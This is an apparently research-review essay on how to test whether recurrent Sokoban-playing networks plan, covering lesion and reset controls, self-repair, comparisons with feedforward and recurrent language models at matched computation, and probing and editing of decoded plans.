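Removing memory from 37 path channels did about four times as much harm as removing it from 37 other channels. This comparison matters most because the groups are the same size, so the larger number of path channels in the network can't explain the difference. The result also shows that the network doesn't rebuild everything from the board in time, or the harm would have been small.

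A weakness of this control is that erasing old information from the 21 unlabelled channels was unlikely to do much harm. The researchers describe these channels as not very useful, and the network has to compute the next move afresh at every step. A tougher control would use channels whose contents the network needs for many steps for some purpose other than its plan. There may not be any in Sokoban, where the whole board is always visible.

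Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the plan instead of deleting it. Across 10,000 moments of play, they edited the channels to change the agent's next action. Edits to the two groups of next-move channels succeeded 99.7% and 98.9% of the time, but this is weak evidence of planning because these channels come just before the output. The 86.3% success rate for the box-path channels is better evidence. Edits to the agent-path channels succeeded only 53.2% of the time, partly because these channels have no influence while the agent is pushing a box.

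Other interventions targeted steps in planning, such as erasing routes that run into walls. On a 20 by 20 level, the researchers made the negative values near one wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They tested the same change in 512 levels, at moments when a planned square next to a negative one was about to lose more than half its activation. The change prevented this loss in 85.1% of cases in channels that represent distant moves, and in 48.9% in channels for the near future, where negative values also help suppress rival routes.

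A specific error like this is better evidence than a lower solve rate. General damage can make an agent fail in many ways, but there is no particular reason for it to produce a route through the one wall whose warning the researchers removed.

The unmodified network fails on winding levels larger than 15 by 15 because the activations along a path fade before its two ends meet. Strengthening the recurrence by multiplying its weights by 1.2 let the network solve such levels up to 25 by 25, but much larger factors made the activations chaotic. The improvement suggests that the strength of the recurrence limits how long a route the network can plan, so a partial lesion should first affect levels with long routes.

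The same types of channel and connection appeared in four more networks trained from different random seeds. However, the solve-rate drops in the table come from one network, and the lesion effect could be quite different in the others.

### Telling lost planning from general damage

The standard control is to lesion the same number of randomly chosen channels, but two sets of 37 channels can differ greatly in how active they are and how strongly they affect later layers. The experimenter should match activity and influence too where possible, and draw many random sets instead of one.

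A full reset erases the whole state, so there is no random cut of the same size to compare it with. One alternative is to reset the state only at the squares along the planned routes in one run, and at the same number of other floor squares in another. If the harm comes from losing the plan and not from general disruption, the first run should show far more of it. Adding random noise as large as the change the reset makes is a cruder option, because it also pushes the network into states it has never been in.

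Comparing easy and hard levels helps only if the experimenter allows for solution length. Suppose a lesion has no effect on planning but gives the agent a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at every move. The agent will then get through 82% of 20-move levels and 55% of 60-move levels. Its success rate is lower on the longer levels only because they give it more chances to fail.

A better comparison uses levels with solutions of similar length, where the obvious first push is a mistake on some levels and safe on others. Taufeeque and colleagues found suitable levels by selecting those that their DRC solved only when given six thinking steps. Without the extra steps, the agent put its first box on a target about four steps too early on these levels, which often blocked the rest of the solution. A lesion that removes planning should harm performance more on these levels than on those where the obvious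 push is safe, while a lesion that only makes the agent's moves less reliable should harm both about equally.

If the network builds up a plan in its state, the harm from a single reset should also depend on when it happens, first rising and then falling over the level. Resetting the state before the first move changes nothing, because the network is already in its initial state. A reset a few steps later destroys a half-formed plan, and one around the tenth step destroys a more complete one. Towards the end of the level, little of the plan remains to be lost. If each reset merely causes a brief disturbance, the harm should depend much less on timing, although fatal mistakes are easier to make at some moments than at others.

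Agents that plan at different speeds allow a sharper version of this test. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron et al., 2026) trained recurrent Sokoban agents that run through their layers once per step. It compared a two-layer agent with a four-layer agent, using probes to read each agent's future path from its activations. The probe thresholds were set so that about 93% of the predicted moves were right. The four-layer agent's plan contained more of its later moves at first, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few steps, and the two performed almost equally well.

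A reset at every step would hold both agents at their first-step plans. If performance drops because planning no longer carries over between steps, the two-layer agent should lose more, even though the intact agents perform equally well. Anokhin and colleagues suggest that the shallower agent makes up for planning less in each step by continuing to plan over several steps, and this lesion would test that explanation directly. The two-layer agent might also be more fragile in general, so the test would need lesions of equal size as a control.

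### Self-repair

A lesion can also lead experimenters to underestimate what a component was doing, because other parts of the network often change their output after the removal in ways that partly restore the network's behaviour. This effect is called self-repair.

Most of the evidence for self-repair, in which a network compensates for a deleted part, comes from language models. Ahmad and colleagues recount that researchers first found backup components in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, by testing it on sentences where it had to supply a person's name. When they deleted the parts that normally copy the name, other parts appeared to take over. McGrath and colleagues then found that whole layers compensate in Chinchilla 7B, and named this the Hydra effect. In the most systematic study before 2026, Rushing and Nanda traced some of the compensation to layers that rescale activations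 and some to neurons that normally counteract the deleted part. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components that seem to compensate for a lesion were already active before it, partly cancelling the output of the part that the experimenter removed. Removing that part also stops the cancellation. Suppose one neuron adds 5 points to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 2, for a total of 3. If the experimenter removes the first neuron's signal, the second stops subtracting and the total falls to 0. The lesion lowers the score by only 3, although the first neuron contributed 5, and the 2-point difference looks like a repair.

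They tested this account on four language models by changing the dose in stages. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 52.7% and 56.6% of the total effect on the true-or-false judgement. For each later component $r$, they measured its contribution $E_r$ to the judgement at different doses $\lambda$ of those neurons and fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

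The constant $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes when the removed neurons provide no information, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how much that contribution changes as they provide more. A negative slope means that the component contributes less when the removed neurons provide more. Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well. If components switched on only after a deletion, their contributions would instead stay flat and then jump.

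This is good evidence against an emergency response in these models on this task. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose effects on words related to truth were easy to interpret, so the proportion that work against the main neurons may not be typical. The relationship also stops being linear at doses beyond −1. Nobody seems to have tested the account in a recurrent game-playing agent.

The DRC has a mechanism that could produce the same illusion. Its rival routes for a box suppress each other, so silencing the channels that hold the winning route should strengthen the other route, and the agent may then use that one to solve the level. A small lesion effect would then reflect a choice between plans, though a reader might conclude the opposite. An experimenter could test this by silencing the channels for both routes together.

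A recurrent network can also recover by working out the lost plan again from the board. A suppressed route should strengthen almost as soon as its rival disappears, while a new plan has to spread outwards from the boxes and targets over several ticks. A lesion study should therefore record the activations for several steps after the cut, as well as the final solve rate, to tell the two kinds of recovery apart. If the network rebuilds its plan, repeating the lesion at every step should also do much more harm than a single cut.

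### Adding computation instead of removing it

Researchers can also test for planning by giving a network extra time, in the form of thinking steps, instead of cutting its recurrence or memory. Guez and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues both found that thinking steps improved DRCs by about 5 points on medium levels, while a plain LSTM gained nothing. Bush and colleagues confirmed that extra steps help their DRC on medium and hard levels.

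A network that gains nothing from extra thinking time may still plan, because it may already take as much time as it needs. Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the benefit of eight thinking steps through training and found that most of it appeared within the first 70 million of about 2 billion training steps. After 200 million training steps, the benefit levelled off on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. They suspect that the network had learned better rules for when to stop and think on medium levels. Extra time can also hurt performance. Their agent solved one large level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more.

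The agent's pacing in circles supports the idea that it seeks extra time to plan on its own. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 cycles on medium levels. When they forced the agent to take six thinking steps first, about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps disappeared. In the smaller DRC(1,1), the figure was just over 60%. The agent's plans were also unusually poor at the start of a cycle, where the probe that predicts box movements had an F1 score of 51.1% on hard levels, compared with 68.1% at the same point in episodes without a cycle.

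They also trained new agents that could choose to stand still, with a penalty ranging from half that of a move to the same as a move. The smaller the penalty, the more the agents stood still, but the total time they spent standing still or walking in circles stayed about the same. This is what one would expect if the two behaviours were interchangeable ways to gain time. Some cycles remained even when the penalty for standing still was low, so a minority of cycles are probably accidents.

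Combining thinking steps with a full reset of the agent's state cannot test whether the state contains a plan, because the reset removes the benefit of thinking whatever the state contains. If the state is reset at every step, each thinking step starts from the same state and the same board, so the tenth produces exactly the same result as the first. Resetting the state once, after the last thinking step, also returns the agent to where it began. Either result would show only that the reset works properly.

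Lesioning selected channels can be more informative. If the plan is in the path channels, erasing them after the thinking steps should remove most of the benefit of those steps, while erasing the same number of other channels should preserve most of it.

| Effect in the intact DRC | With a full reset every step | If only the path channels lose their memory, and they hold the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking steps add about 5 points on medium levels | No gain, by construction | Much smaller gain |
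| Six thinking steps remove about 75% of early cycles | No cycles removed, by construction | Fewer cycles removed |
| The agent leaves a cycle after a few steps | It repeats the cycle until time runs out, if it always takes its top-rated move | More cycles, and longer ones |

A single full reset in the middle of a level would also be a useful test, because the design alone doesn't determine how the reset affects pacing. If the agent paces when its plan is incomplete, it should start pacing again within a few steps of the reset, and giving it thinking steps right after the reset should prevent most of this pacing.

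Varying the timing of a single reset could also show how thinking steps help. They seem to help mainly by stopping the agent from pushing its first box too early. If so, an agent that is given six thinking steps and then places its first box correctly should keep much of its advantage even if a reset erases the rest of its plan, because it has already avoided the mistake.

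## Training a network without recurrence or memory

Unlike a lesion, training-time removal requires training a second network, and the experimenter has to decide what, if anything, replaces the missing part. If a DRC(3,3) runs one tick instead of three and nothing replaces the other two, it loses two thirds of its computation before each move. Extra layers can restore the computation, but they also add parameters. Depending on these choices, the retraining gap can be large, small or even negative.

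### Why the two networks cannot match in every respect

A recurrent network uses the same weights several times. Suppose its core has $D$ layers and runs $N$ ticks per move, and let the width $w$ be the number of activations that a layer stores for each square. The number of weights in a convolutional layer grows with the square of its width. For some constant $k$, the parameters $P$, the multiplications per square and move $C$, and the serial depth $S$ are then

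$$P = kDw^2, \qquad C = kDNw^2, \qquad S = DN$$

For a feedforward network with $L$ layers of width $v$, they are

$$P = kLv^2, \qquad C = kLv^2, \qquad S = L$$

The feedforward network uses each weight once per square, so $C$ equals $P$. In the recurrent network, $C$ is $N$ times $P$. If $N$ is greater than 1, no choice of $L$ and $v$ lets the feedforward network match the recurrent one in both $C$ and $P$. The table compares four feedforward networks with the core of a DRC(3,3).

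| Feedforward network | Parameters | Computation per move | Serial depth at the first move | Serial depth by the tenth move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, same width | same | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/30 |
| 9 layers, 58% of the width | same | 1/3 | same | 1/10 |
| 9 layers, same width | 3 times | same | same | 1/10 |
| 90 layers, 32% of the width | 3 times | same | 10 times | same |

The last two columns conflict because the DRC's chain of computation gets longer with every move, while a feedforward network starts over at each one. A feedforward network deep enough to match the DRC on the tenth move is ten times as deep as it should be for the first.

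Rusch and colleagues trained two controls for their looping transformer, which carries nothing between steps. One control applies the same block only once and has the same 0.5 million parameters. The other stacks 16 separate copies of the block, which matches the computation of 16 loops but takes about 8 million parameters. On 20 robot-manipulation tasks, the looping network averaged 69.7% success, compared with 68.5% for the stacked network and 33.0% for the single block. Removing the loops lowered success by about 1 percentage point when computation was matched and about 37 points when parameters were matched. In Sokoban, the single block learned almost nothing, and the stacked network reached only about half the looping network's success rate.

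Recurrence can also make a network worse at equal computation. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) trained language models that all apply 20 layers per word fragment. Some had 20 different layers, while others ran a shared block two, four or eight times and had 61%, 41% or 31% as many parameters. Models that reused their layers more predicted text worse. A model with 410 million parameters that ran its block four times did as well as a non-recurrent model with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion. Predicting text draws on many stored facts, which may be why losing parameters hurts more there than in Sokoban.

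A control may match a recurrent network's computation only on some inputs. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) compares a recurrent network that runs one iteration per input element with a seven-layer control, chosen to use about the same average computation on training inputs of 2 to 10 elements. On an input of 40 elements, the recurrent network runs four times as many iterations as on the longest training input, while the control still has seven layers. A DRC gets a similar advantage when it walks in a circle before its first push. It does the same amount of computation per move as its control, but it can use the computation from several moves to make one decision.

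Resetting the carried state at every step, in both training and testing, is the cleanest way to remove only the memory because it leaves the architecture unchanged. A DRC(3,3) trained this way has the same number of parameters, ticks and layers as the original, and its lesion effect and retraining gap are directly comparable. Rusch and colleagues trained a stateless DRC(3,3) as another baseline for their looping transformer, which outperformed it, but they didn't train the version with memory under the same conditions.

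Resetting a DRC(1,1) also reduces the number of parameters it can use, though its official parameter count stays the same. The network runs only one tick per move, so after a reset the weights that read earlier activations receive only zeros, and the forget gate has no effect.

### Training length, tuning and seeds

Networks learn at different speeds, so a comparison at a single point in training doesn't separate learning speed from final ability. Researchers usually match the number of environment steps, which gives both networks the same amount of experience but not necessarily the same training time or computation. Training shortcuts can complicate the comparison further. Schwethelm and colleagues trained looped language models by sending the learning signal back through only the later loops. This saved about 30% of the training computation per token, which they used to train on more text.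 The models predicted text better, even though each loop contributed less.

Training settings such as the learning rate can favour the architecture they were tuned for. Guez and colleagues tuned theirs for the DRC on Sokoban, then tried several ResNet designs and kept the best. Taufeeque and colleagues used one set of settings, which they had tuned on both networks. Schwethelm and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and batch size separately for each architecture and found that the best values agreed, which is a good reason to use the same values across architectures.

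The number of layers also needs tuning. If an experimenter tunes the depth of a recurrent network and then trains a non-recurrent network with the same depth, the second network may do badly only because it needs more layers.

Random seeds matter most when the gap between the two architectures is a few points. Guez and colleagues averaged five runs for each main curve, and Anokhin and colleagues used three for each configuration. With so few runs, the experimenter should report the variation between them and use the same rule for both architectures to choose which runs to show.

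### The original comparison

Later studies build on a comparison by Guez and colleagues, who trained several networks on unfiltered Sokoban levels and tested them on new ones. The CNN in the table is a convolutional network without the ResNet's skip connections. The LSTM has three layers and three ticks like the DRC, but it compresses the board into a single list of 200 numbers instead of storing a separate set for each square.

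| Network | Recurrent | State laid out like the board | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | yes | yes | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | no | no carried state | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | no | no carried state | 25% | 92% |
| LSTM(3,3) | yes | no | 5% | 74% |

The DRC led the ResNet by 66 points early in training and by 3 points at the end. Recurrence thus helped the network learn the game much faster, but only slightly increased the number of ordinary levels it eventually solved. The final 3 points still matter, because the ResNet failed four times as many levels as the DRC.

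The LSTM's score shows how much performance depends on the kind of recurrence. It scored 22 points below the ResNet, so a researcher who had tested no other recurrent network might have concluded that recurrence is harmful in Sokoban. The DRC combines recurrence with a spatial layout, so comparing it with the ResNet doesn't show how much either feature would achieve without the other.

Guez and colleagues also tested three networks with planning built into their architecture. I2A, which uses a learned simulator to imagine possible futures, solved 84% of the levels. ATreeC solved 57%, and the value iteration network solved 56%. All three solved fewer levels than the plain CNN, so a network's solve rate is a poor measure of how much it plans.

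A separate experiment tested what ticks contribute by comparing networks that all keep their carried state and apply nine layers per move. The DRC(9,1), which has nine different layers and one tick, learned more slowly than the DRC(3,3) at first but reached a similar final score. After a billion steps of training on medium levels, the DRC(9,1) had overtaken the DRC(3,3), solving 94% against 91.5%. The retraining gap for ticks was therefore slightly negative, though the DRC(9,1) had three times as many layers to train. This suggests that extra layers can replace ticks in this game. Ticks don't fully replace layers, since the DRC(1,9), which repeats a single layer nine times, did worse than the DRC(3,3).

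### A DRC trained without memory

The same paper's most direct evidence about memory is in an appendix on how the researchers made their levels. To find difficult levels, they trained a DRC(1,1) whose state they reset at every time step. It solved around 95% of the unfiltered levels, which they also call the easy set.

This network can do very little serial computation. It applies one recurrent layer per move, and the reset also removes the pooled summary of the board, because the layer computes that summary from its previous output. Because of the filter sizes, the activations at each square depend on a patch of the board less than five squares wide. Only the small output network, with 256 hidden units, can combine information from distant parts of the board.

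The appendix doesn't report how long the network trained or how an otherwise identical DRC(1,1) with memory performed. Still, no network can solve more than 100% of levels, so the retraining gap for memory on this set is at most about 5 points. Most ordinary levels evidently don't require a network to carry information from one move to the next.

### How training length and difficulty change the gap

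Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the comparison between the DRC(3,3) and the ResNet with twice as much training, and also tested both networks on medium levels. They trained the networks only on unfiltered levels.

| Training steps | Unfiltered: ResNet | Unfiltered: DRC | Gap | Medium: ResNet | Medium: DRC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8% | 95.4% | 7.6 | 18.6% | 47.9% | 29.3 |
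| 500 million | 93.1% | 97.9% | 4.8 | 39.7% | 66.6% | 26.9 |
| 1 billion | 95.4% | 99.2% | 3.8 | 50.0% | 70.4% | 20.4 |
| 2 billion | 97.9% | 99.3% | 1.4 | 59.4% | 76.6% | 17.2 |

The retraining gap for the same two architectures ranges from 1.4 to 29.3 points. The gap shrinks on both sets of levels as training continues, but it is always much larger on medium levels. A paper could make recurrence look essential by reporting only the top right of this table, or almost irrelevant by reporting only the bottom left.

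Both networks improved with more training, but the ResNet's failure rate did not fall relative to the DRC's. On medium levels, the ResNet failed 1.6 times as often as the DRC after 100 million steps and 1.7 times as often after 2 billion. On unfiltered levels, the ratio rose from 2.7 to 3. The gap in percentage points shrank there largely because the DRC already solved almost all the levels and had little room to improve.

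It isn't clear whether the ResNet would eventually catch up with the DRC on medium levels. Between 1 and 2 billion steps, the ResNet gained 9.4 points and the DRC gained 6.2, so neither had clearly stopped improving. The researchers lowered the learning rate to a hundredth of its initial value during training, so the curves can't simply be extended to 4 billion steps.

The table comes from one selected run of each network. The unfiltered test set had 1,000 levels, so the final gap of 1.4 points is 14 levels. The medium scores come from 50,000 levels, so they are much more precise for the networks tested, but another seed could still give a different result. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained five seeds of each architecture. They found that the learning curves of the DRC(3,3) and the ResNet were compatible with the original ones, but the DRC(1,1) was unstable and didn't reproduce its original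 curve.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe an earlier reproduction of the DRC(3,3) that learned considerably more slowly than the original and reached a lower peak performance. If the recurrent network comes from one team and the feedforward network from another, the retraining gap between them could therefore mostly reflect differences in the teams' code.

### Parameters and computation in the ResNet comparison

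In the replication, the DRC(3,3) did better than the ResNet with fewer than half as many parameters (1.29 million versus 3.07 million). The original paper, however, lists 2.04 million parameters for the DRC and 52.6 million for the Sokoban ResNet, a ratio of about 26 to 1. When Taufeeque and colleagues asked about this, the original researchers confirmed that the replicated architecture was comparable in size to theirs and that some of the printed numbers were typographical errors.

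Total parameter counts are only a rough guide, because many of each network's parameters are outside the layers being compared. Based on the published layer sizes, the final output network has about 0.82 million parameters in the DRC and 1.64 million in the ResNet. The DRC's three recurrent layers have 0.45 million, while the ResNet's convolutions have 1.43 million.

Because the DRC runs its layers three times per move, the two networks do nearly the same amount of computation. Based on the layer sizes, the DRC performs about 136 million multiplications per move and the ResNet about 144 million. Within a single move, the ResNet applies more layers in sequence, with 27 convolutions to the DRC's nine layer applications. Counted across moves, the DRC's sequence reaches the same length at the third move and is longer from the fourth onwards. So a lack of parameters or of computation per move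 can't explain why the ResNet does worse.

The DRC and the ResNet still differ in more than recurrence. The DRC has gates, gives every layer a fresh copy of the encoded board, and passes on a pooled summary of the whole board between ticks. The ResNet has none of these, and its filters and most of its layers are larger. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) argues that comparing complete designs of looped language models can't determine which of their differences caused a result. Its experiments instead changed one part of the design at a time and kept the data and the amount of computation fixed. By this standard, the gap between the DRC and the ResNet measures the advantage of one whole architecture over another, and recurrence may account for only part of it.

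### How the medium and hard levels favour some networks

The large gap on medium levels has another possible cause. Guez and colleagues built the medium set by keeping only levels that the memoryless DRC(1,1) failed ten times. The medium levels are therefore difficult, but they were also selected because a particular network without memory couldn't solve them.

Testing only on levels that a memoryless network failed can distort a comparison with recurrent networks. Suppose that all memoryless networks fail the same 5% of levels and all recurrent networks fail a different 5%. Both kinds solve 95% of the full set, but on the filtered set memoryless networks solve none of the levels and recurrent networks solve all of them. The gap grows from 0 to 100 percentage points, although neither kind is better at the game.

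The real bias must be much weaker than this, because the ResNet eventually solved 59.4% of medium levels. It is far deeper than the DRC(1,1) and needn't share its weaknesses. The filter also removes many levels that are easy for any network. A level that the memoryless network solved on one attempt in five would have only an 11% chance of remaining unsolved after ten attempts.

The learning table allows a rough check of whether the filter favours networks with memory. The ResNet solved 95.4% of unfiltered levels after 1 billion steps, as did the DRC after 100 million. At those points, the ResNet was slightly ahead on medium levels, with 50.0% against 47.9%. After 2 billion steps, the ResNet matched the DRC's 500-million-step score of 97.9% on unfiltered levels but trailed on medium levels, with 59.4% against 66.6%. If the filter strongly favoured networks with memory, the DRC should have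 led clearly both times. Taufeeque and colleagues compared many more checkpoints and also found that ResNets and DRCs with similar scores on easier levels tend to have similar scores on harder ones. Most of the gap on medium levels therefore seems to come from the ResNet learning the whole game more slowly, though the filter may still modestly favour networks with memory.

The hard set has a different bias. To build it, Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on a mixture of easy and medium levels until it solved about 85%. They then went through a separate collection of medium levels and took the first 3,332 that it failed ten times. So both a memoryless DRC(1,1) and a DRC(3,3) with memory have failed every hard level. This filtering may lower the scores of later DRCs more than those of ResNets, because DRCs are more likely to share the filtering network's weaknesses. A small retraining gap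 on hard levels would therefore be weak evidence that memory is unimportant.

An experimenter can avoid both biases by measuring difficulty without a neural network, for example by the length of the shortest solution. Taufeeque and colleagues have published the solutions their conventional solver found.

### Recurrence and depth with computation held fixed

In the most careful comparison so far, Anokhin and colleagues trained ConvLSTM agents with and without a state that passes between moves, and gave both kinds about the same amount of computation per move. Neither kind uses ticks, so matching their parameters doesn't conflict with matching their computation, and the main difference between them is the carried state.

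They also let each kind of agent find its own best shape. An agent has $L$ layers, and each layer contains $E$ blocks, called experts, that work side by side. If a block of width $d$ costs $C(d)$, the work per move is approximately

$$W \approx L \cdot E \cdot C(d)$$

For the same $W$, an agent can have many thin layers or a few layers with more or wider blocks. Anokhin and colleagues tried many such combinations at three budgets, with three seeds each and 50 million training steps. For every depth, they picked the combination with the highest average return in training and tested it on 1,000 unfiltered levels.

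| Layers | Small budget: with memory | Small budget: without | Medium budget: with memory | Medium budget: without | Large budget: with memory | Large budget: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 3.2% | 93.2% | 3.9% | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 91.9% | 30.5% | 96.2% | 39.0% | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 92.7% | 59.6% | 96.7% | 68.9% | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 86.1% | 74.6% | 93.4% | 86.7% | 95.7% | 92.0% |
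| 16 | 79.0% | 73.2% | 88.7% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 93.0% |

Agents with memory did best with two to four layers, while those without it needed eight or sixteen and still did worse at every budget. With each kind at its best depth, the retraining gap is 18.1 points at the small budget, 9.9 at the medium one and 5.7 at the large one. More computation per move can therefore make up for much of the missing memory, especially when it comes from extra layers.

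The table also shows that a poor choice of depth can be very misleading. At the large budget, the gap is about 92 points with one layer. With sixteen layers it is slightly negative, although the recurrent agents' scores varied a lot between seeds. A researcher who found that four layers were best with memory, and then removed the memory without changing the depth, would report a gap of 20 points. More than two thirds of that gap would disappear if the network without memory could have more layers.

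The results for the one-layer agents without memory seem to contradict those of Guez and colleagues, whose memoryless DRC(1,1) solved around 95% of unfiltered levels. Part of the reason may be that the one-layer agents trained for 50 million steps, which is short for these studies. The output networks also differ. In the DRC, every square has its own connections to the output network, so the output network can learn relations between distant squares. Anokhin and colleagues' agents first pool the activations across the board, which discards much of the information about where things are. A feedforward network's score can therefore depend as much on its last few layers as on its lack of memory.

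The comparison may still favour the agents with memory, because a ConvLSTM has gates and a stored state designed for use over time, and in the version without memory the stored state is always zero. Anokhin and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the ConvGLU, a simpler block that has a convolution and a gate but no stored state. Here the two kinds of agent differ only in one connection, which feeds the final activations from the previous move into the first layer. The agents with this connection again stopped benefiting from extra layers sooner than those without it, at both the small and the medium budget, so the ConvLSTM's gates and stored state can't be the whole explanation.

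Training difficulties may explain why the recurrent agents got worse with more than four layers. Anokhin and colleagues trained on stretches of 20 moves, and the learning signal has to travel back through every layer of every move, so in a sixteen-layer agent it may pass through 320 layers. They acknowledge that this could make deep recurrent agents harder to train. The best depth of two to four layers may therefore reflect the training method as well as what the game requires.

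Their probes suggest how memory replaces layers. The two-layer agent's plan caught up with the four-layer agent's, and a one-layer agent's plan likewise gained on an eight-layer agent's over the first few moves but never fully caught up. All these agents had the same width and used roughly the same computation per move, and the researchers compared them on the 906 test levels that every agent solved.

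An agent without memory can't spread its work over several moves like this, which would explain why it gains so much from extra layers. The scores of these agents show that depth partly replaces the carried state, but Anokhin and colleagues probed only agents with memory, so their results don't show whether the deeper agents without memory use the extra layers to form plans.

### The same comparison in language modelling

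Anokhin and colleagues also trained transformers, with and without recurrence, to predict the next word fragment in about a billion fragments of web text. The recurrent version fed its final activations for one fragment into its first layer for the next. Both versions could look back at earlier text through attention, so removing recurrence took away a way to continue a computation from one fragment to the next, but not access to the earlier text.

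At the small budget, a recurrent model with 2 layers reached a validation loss of about 3.51, comparable to that of the best model without recurrence, which had 16 layers. Across all the settings tested, recurrent models did best with 2 or 4 layers, while models without recurrence kept improving up to 16 or 32. The retraining gap was therefore small when each kind of model had its best depth. Unlike in Sokoban, extra layers made up for nearly all of the benefit of the recurrent connection.

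This comparison is less controlled than the ConvGLU experiment. To keep training stable and save memory, the researchers gave the recurrent model extra normalization, a fresh copy of the current word fragment at every layer, and attention data shared across its parallel blocks. Sharing the attention data by itself raised the model's loss by about 0.02.

The recurrent model also took much longer to train than the transformer. A transformer can process all the positions in a training text at once, but a recurrent model must process them in order. In a preliminary speed test on the same hardware, with texts of 64 fragments, the two-layer recurrent model processed about 210,000 fragments per second and the sixteen-layer transformer about 1,030,000. If the researchers had matched training time instead of the amount of text, the transformer would have trained on nearly five times as much text as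 the recurrent model and might well have outperformed it.

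## When the network trained without recurrence still plans

In Sokoban, extra layers make up for much of the missing memory, and a feedforward network could use them to plan. It could extend its routes at every layer, as a DRC does at every tick, finish them within a single move and start again at the next. As Anokhin and colleagues put it, recurrence changes where sequential computation happens but doesn't remove the need for it. A feedforward network is still at a disadvantage, because it has to learn filters for extending routes separately in each layer, while a recurrent network can learn one set and reuse it at every tick.

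If a network trained without recurrence plans this way, the retraining gap is the difference between two planners. Researchers can't tell from the solve rate whether the network plans, so they have to examine its activations. Two teams have done this with ResNets that play Sokoban.

### How to look for a plan

Bush and colleagues use a three-step procedure that doesn't require recurrence. The researcher first guesses what the network would represent if it planned, and trains probes to read this from its activations. Bush and colleagues labelled each square of the board with the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it and the direction in which the agent will next step onto it. Either label can also be "never". Both depend on what the agent does later, so the researcher can label the squares only after the agent finishes the level.

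The probe should be too simple to compute the answer itself. The smallest probes in the study have 160 parameters and read the activations at one square. The researcher should also train the same kind of probe on the raw board for comparison. Probes that read a 3 by 3 patch had F1 scores for the four push directions of 92% to 94% on the DRC's activations and 40% to 42% on the board.

The second step is to follow the decoded plan as it forms, after each tick in a recurrent network or after each layer in a ResNet. The third is to rewrite the plan inside the network and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

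Bush and colleagues also used this procedure to reject the hypothesis that their DRC stores its plan as a list of its next ten actions. Probes with 10,240 parameters that read a whole layer predicted those actions only slightly better than probes that read the raw board.

A failed probe is weaker evidence against planning in general, because the network may represent its plan in a form the researcher didn't probe for. When Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, a maze game with ghosts, they found little sign that it represented its route for the rest of the episode. But other probes could predict which squares it would visit in the next 16 steps.

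### Plans in the DRC as a yardstick

On the standard hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues measured how well their probes predicted the DRC's behaviour and how often editing the activations changed its next action as intended.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Successful interventions, average | Successful interventions, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next box push from each square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
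| Direction of the agent's next move at each square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target the agent will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Let $h$ be the activations and $p$ the probe's vector for the desired direction, so that $h \cdot p$ is the probe's score for that direction. The researchers raised this score to a chosen value $\alpha$ while changing the activations as little as possible:

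$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\max(0,\; \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. They edited only the square the box or agent was on, so the rest of the plan still followed the old route. This may be one reason about half of the box interventions failed.

Another reason they give is that the agent resists pushes that would quickly make the level unsolvable. The best-case figure of 82.5% is meant to allow for this by counting a success if any of the three alternative directions works. However, three independent attempts with a 49.3% chance each would produce at least one success 87% of the time, so the best-case figure doesn't support their explanation by itself. The average is the better guide to how reliably a single edit works.

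The table also shows that a probe can predict well from activations that have little influence on the agent. The probe for the next box had an F1 score of 74.2%, but editing the activations it read changed the agent's action only 5.5% of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) attribute the probes' weaker results partly to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Editing the path channels directly worked better, especially for agent movements.

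Bush and colleagues used easier levels but required the agent to follow an entire new route. They designed 25 levels in which the agent can reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it can push one box to a target by a short or a long route. They flipped and rotated these to get 200 levels of each type. The agent normally takes the short route.

At every step, the researchers added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector to start the agent or box on the long route, until it made that first move. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

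| DRC layer | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, so a disturbance on the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The result for boxes in the first layer is therefore much less impressive than the result for the third. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also follows the long route a few steps after the intervention, which suggests that the intervention changed the agent's plan as well as its next move.

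### Trading ticks for layers

Bush and colleagues also studied a DRC(1,9), with one layer and nine ticks, and a DRC(9,1), with nine layers and one tick. Both have memory, so the comparison tests only whether planning needs more than one tick.

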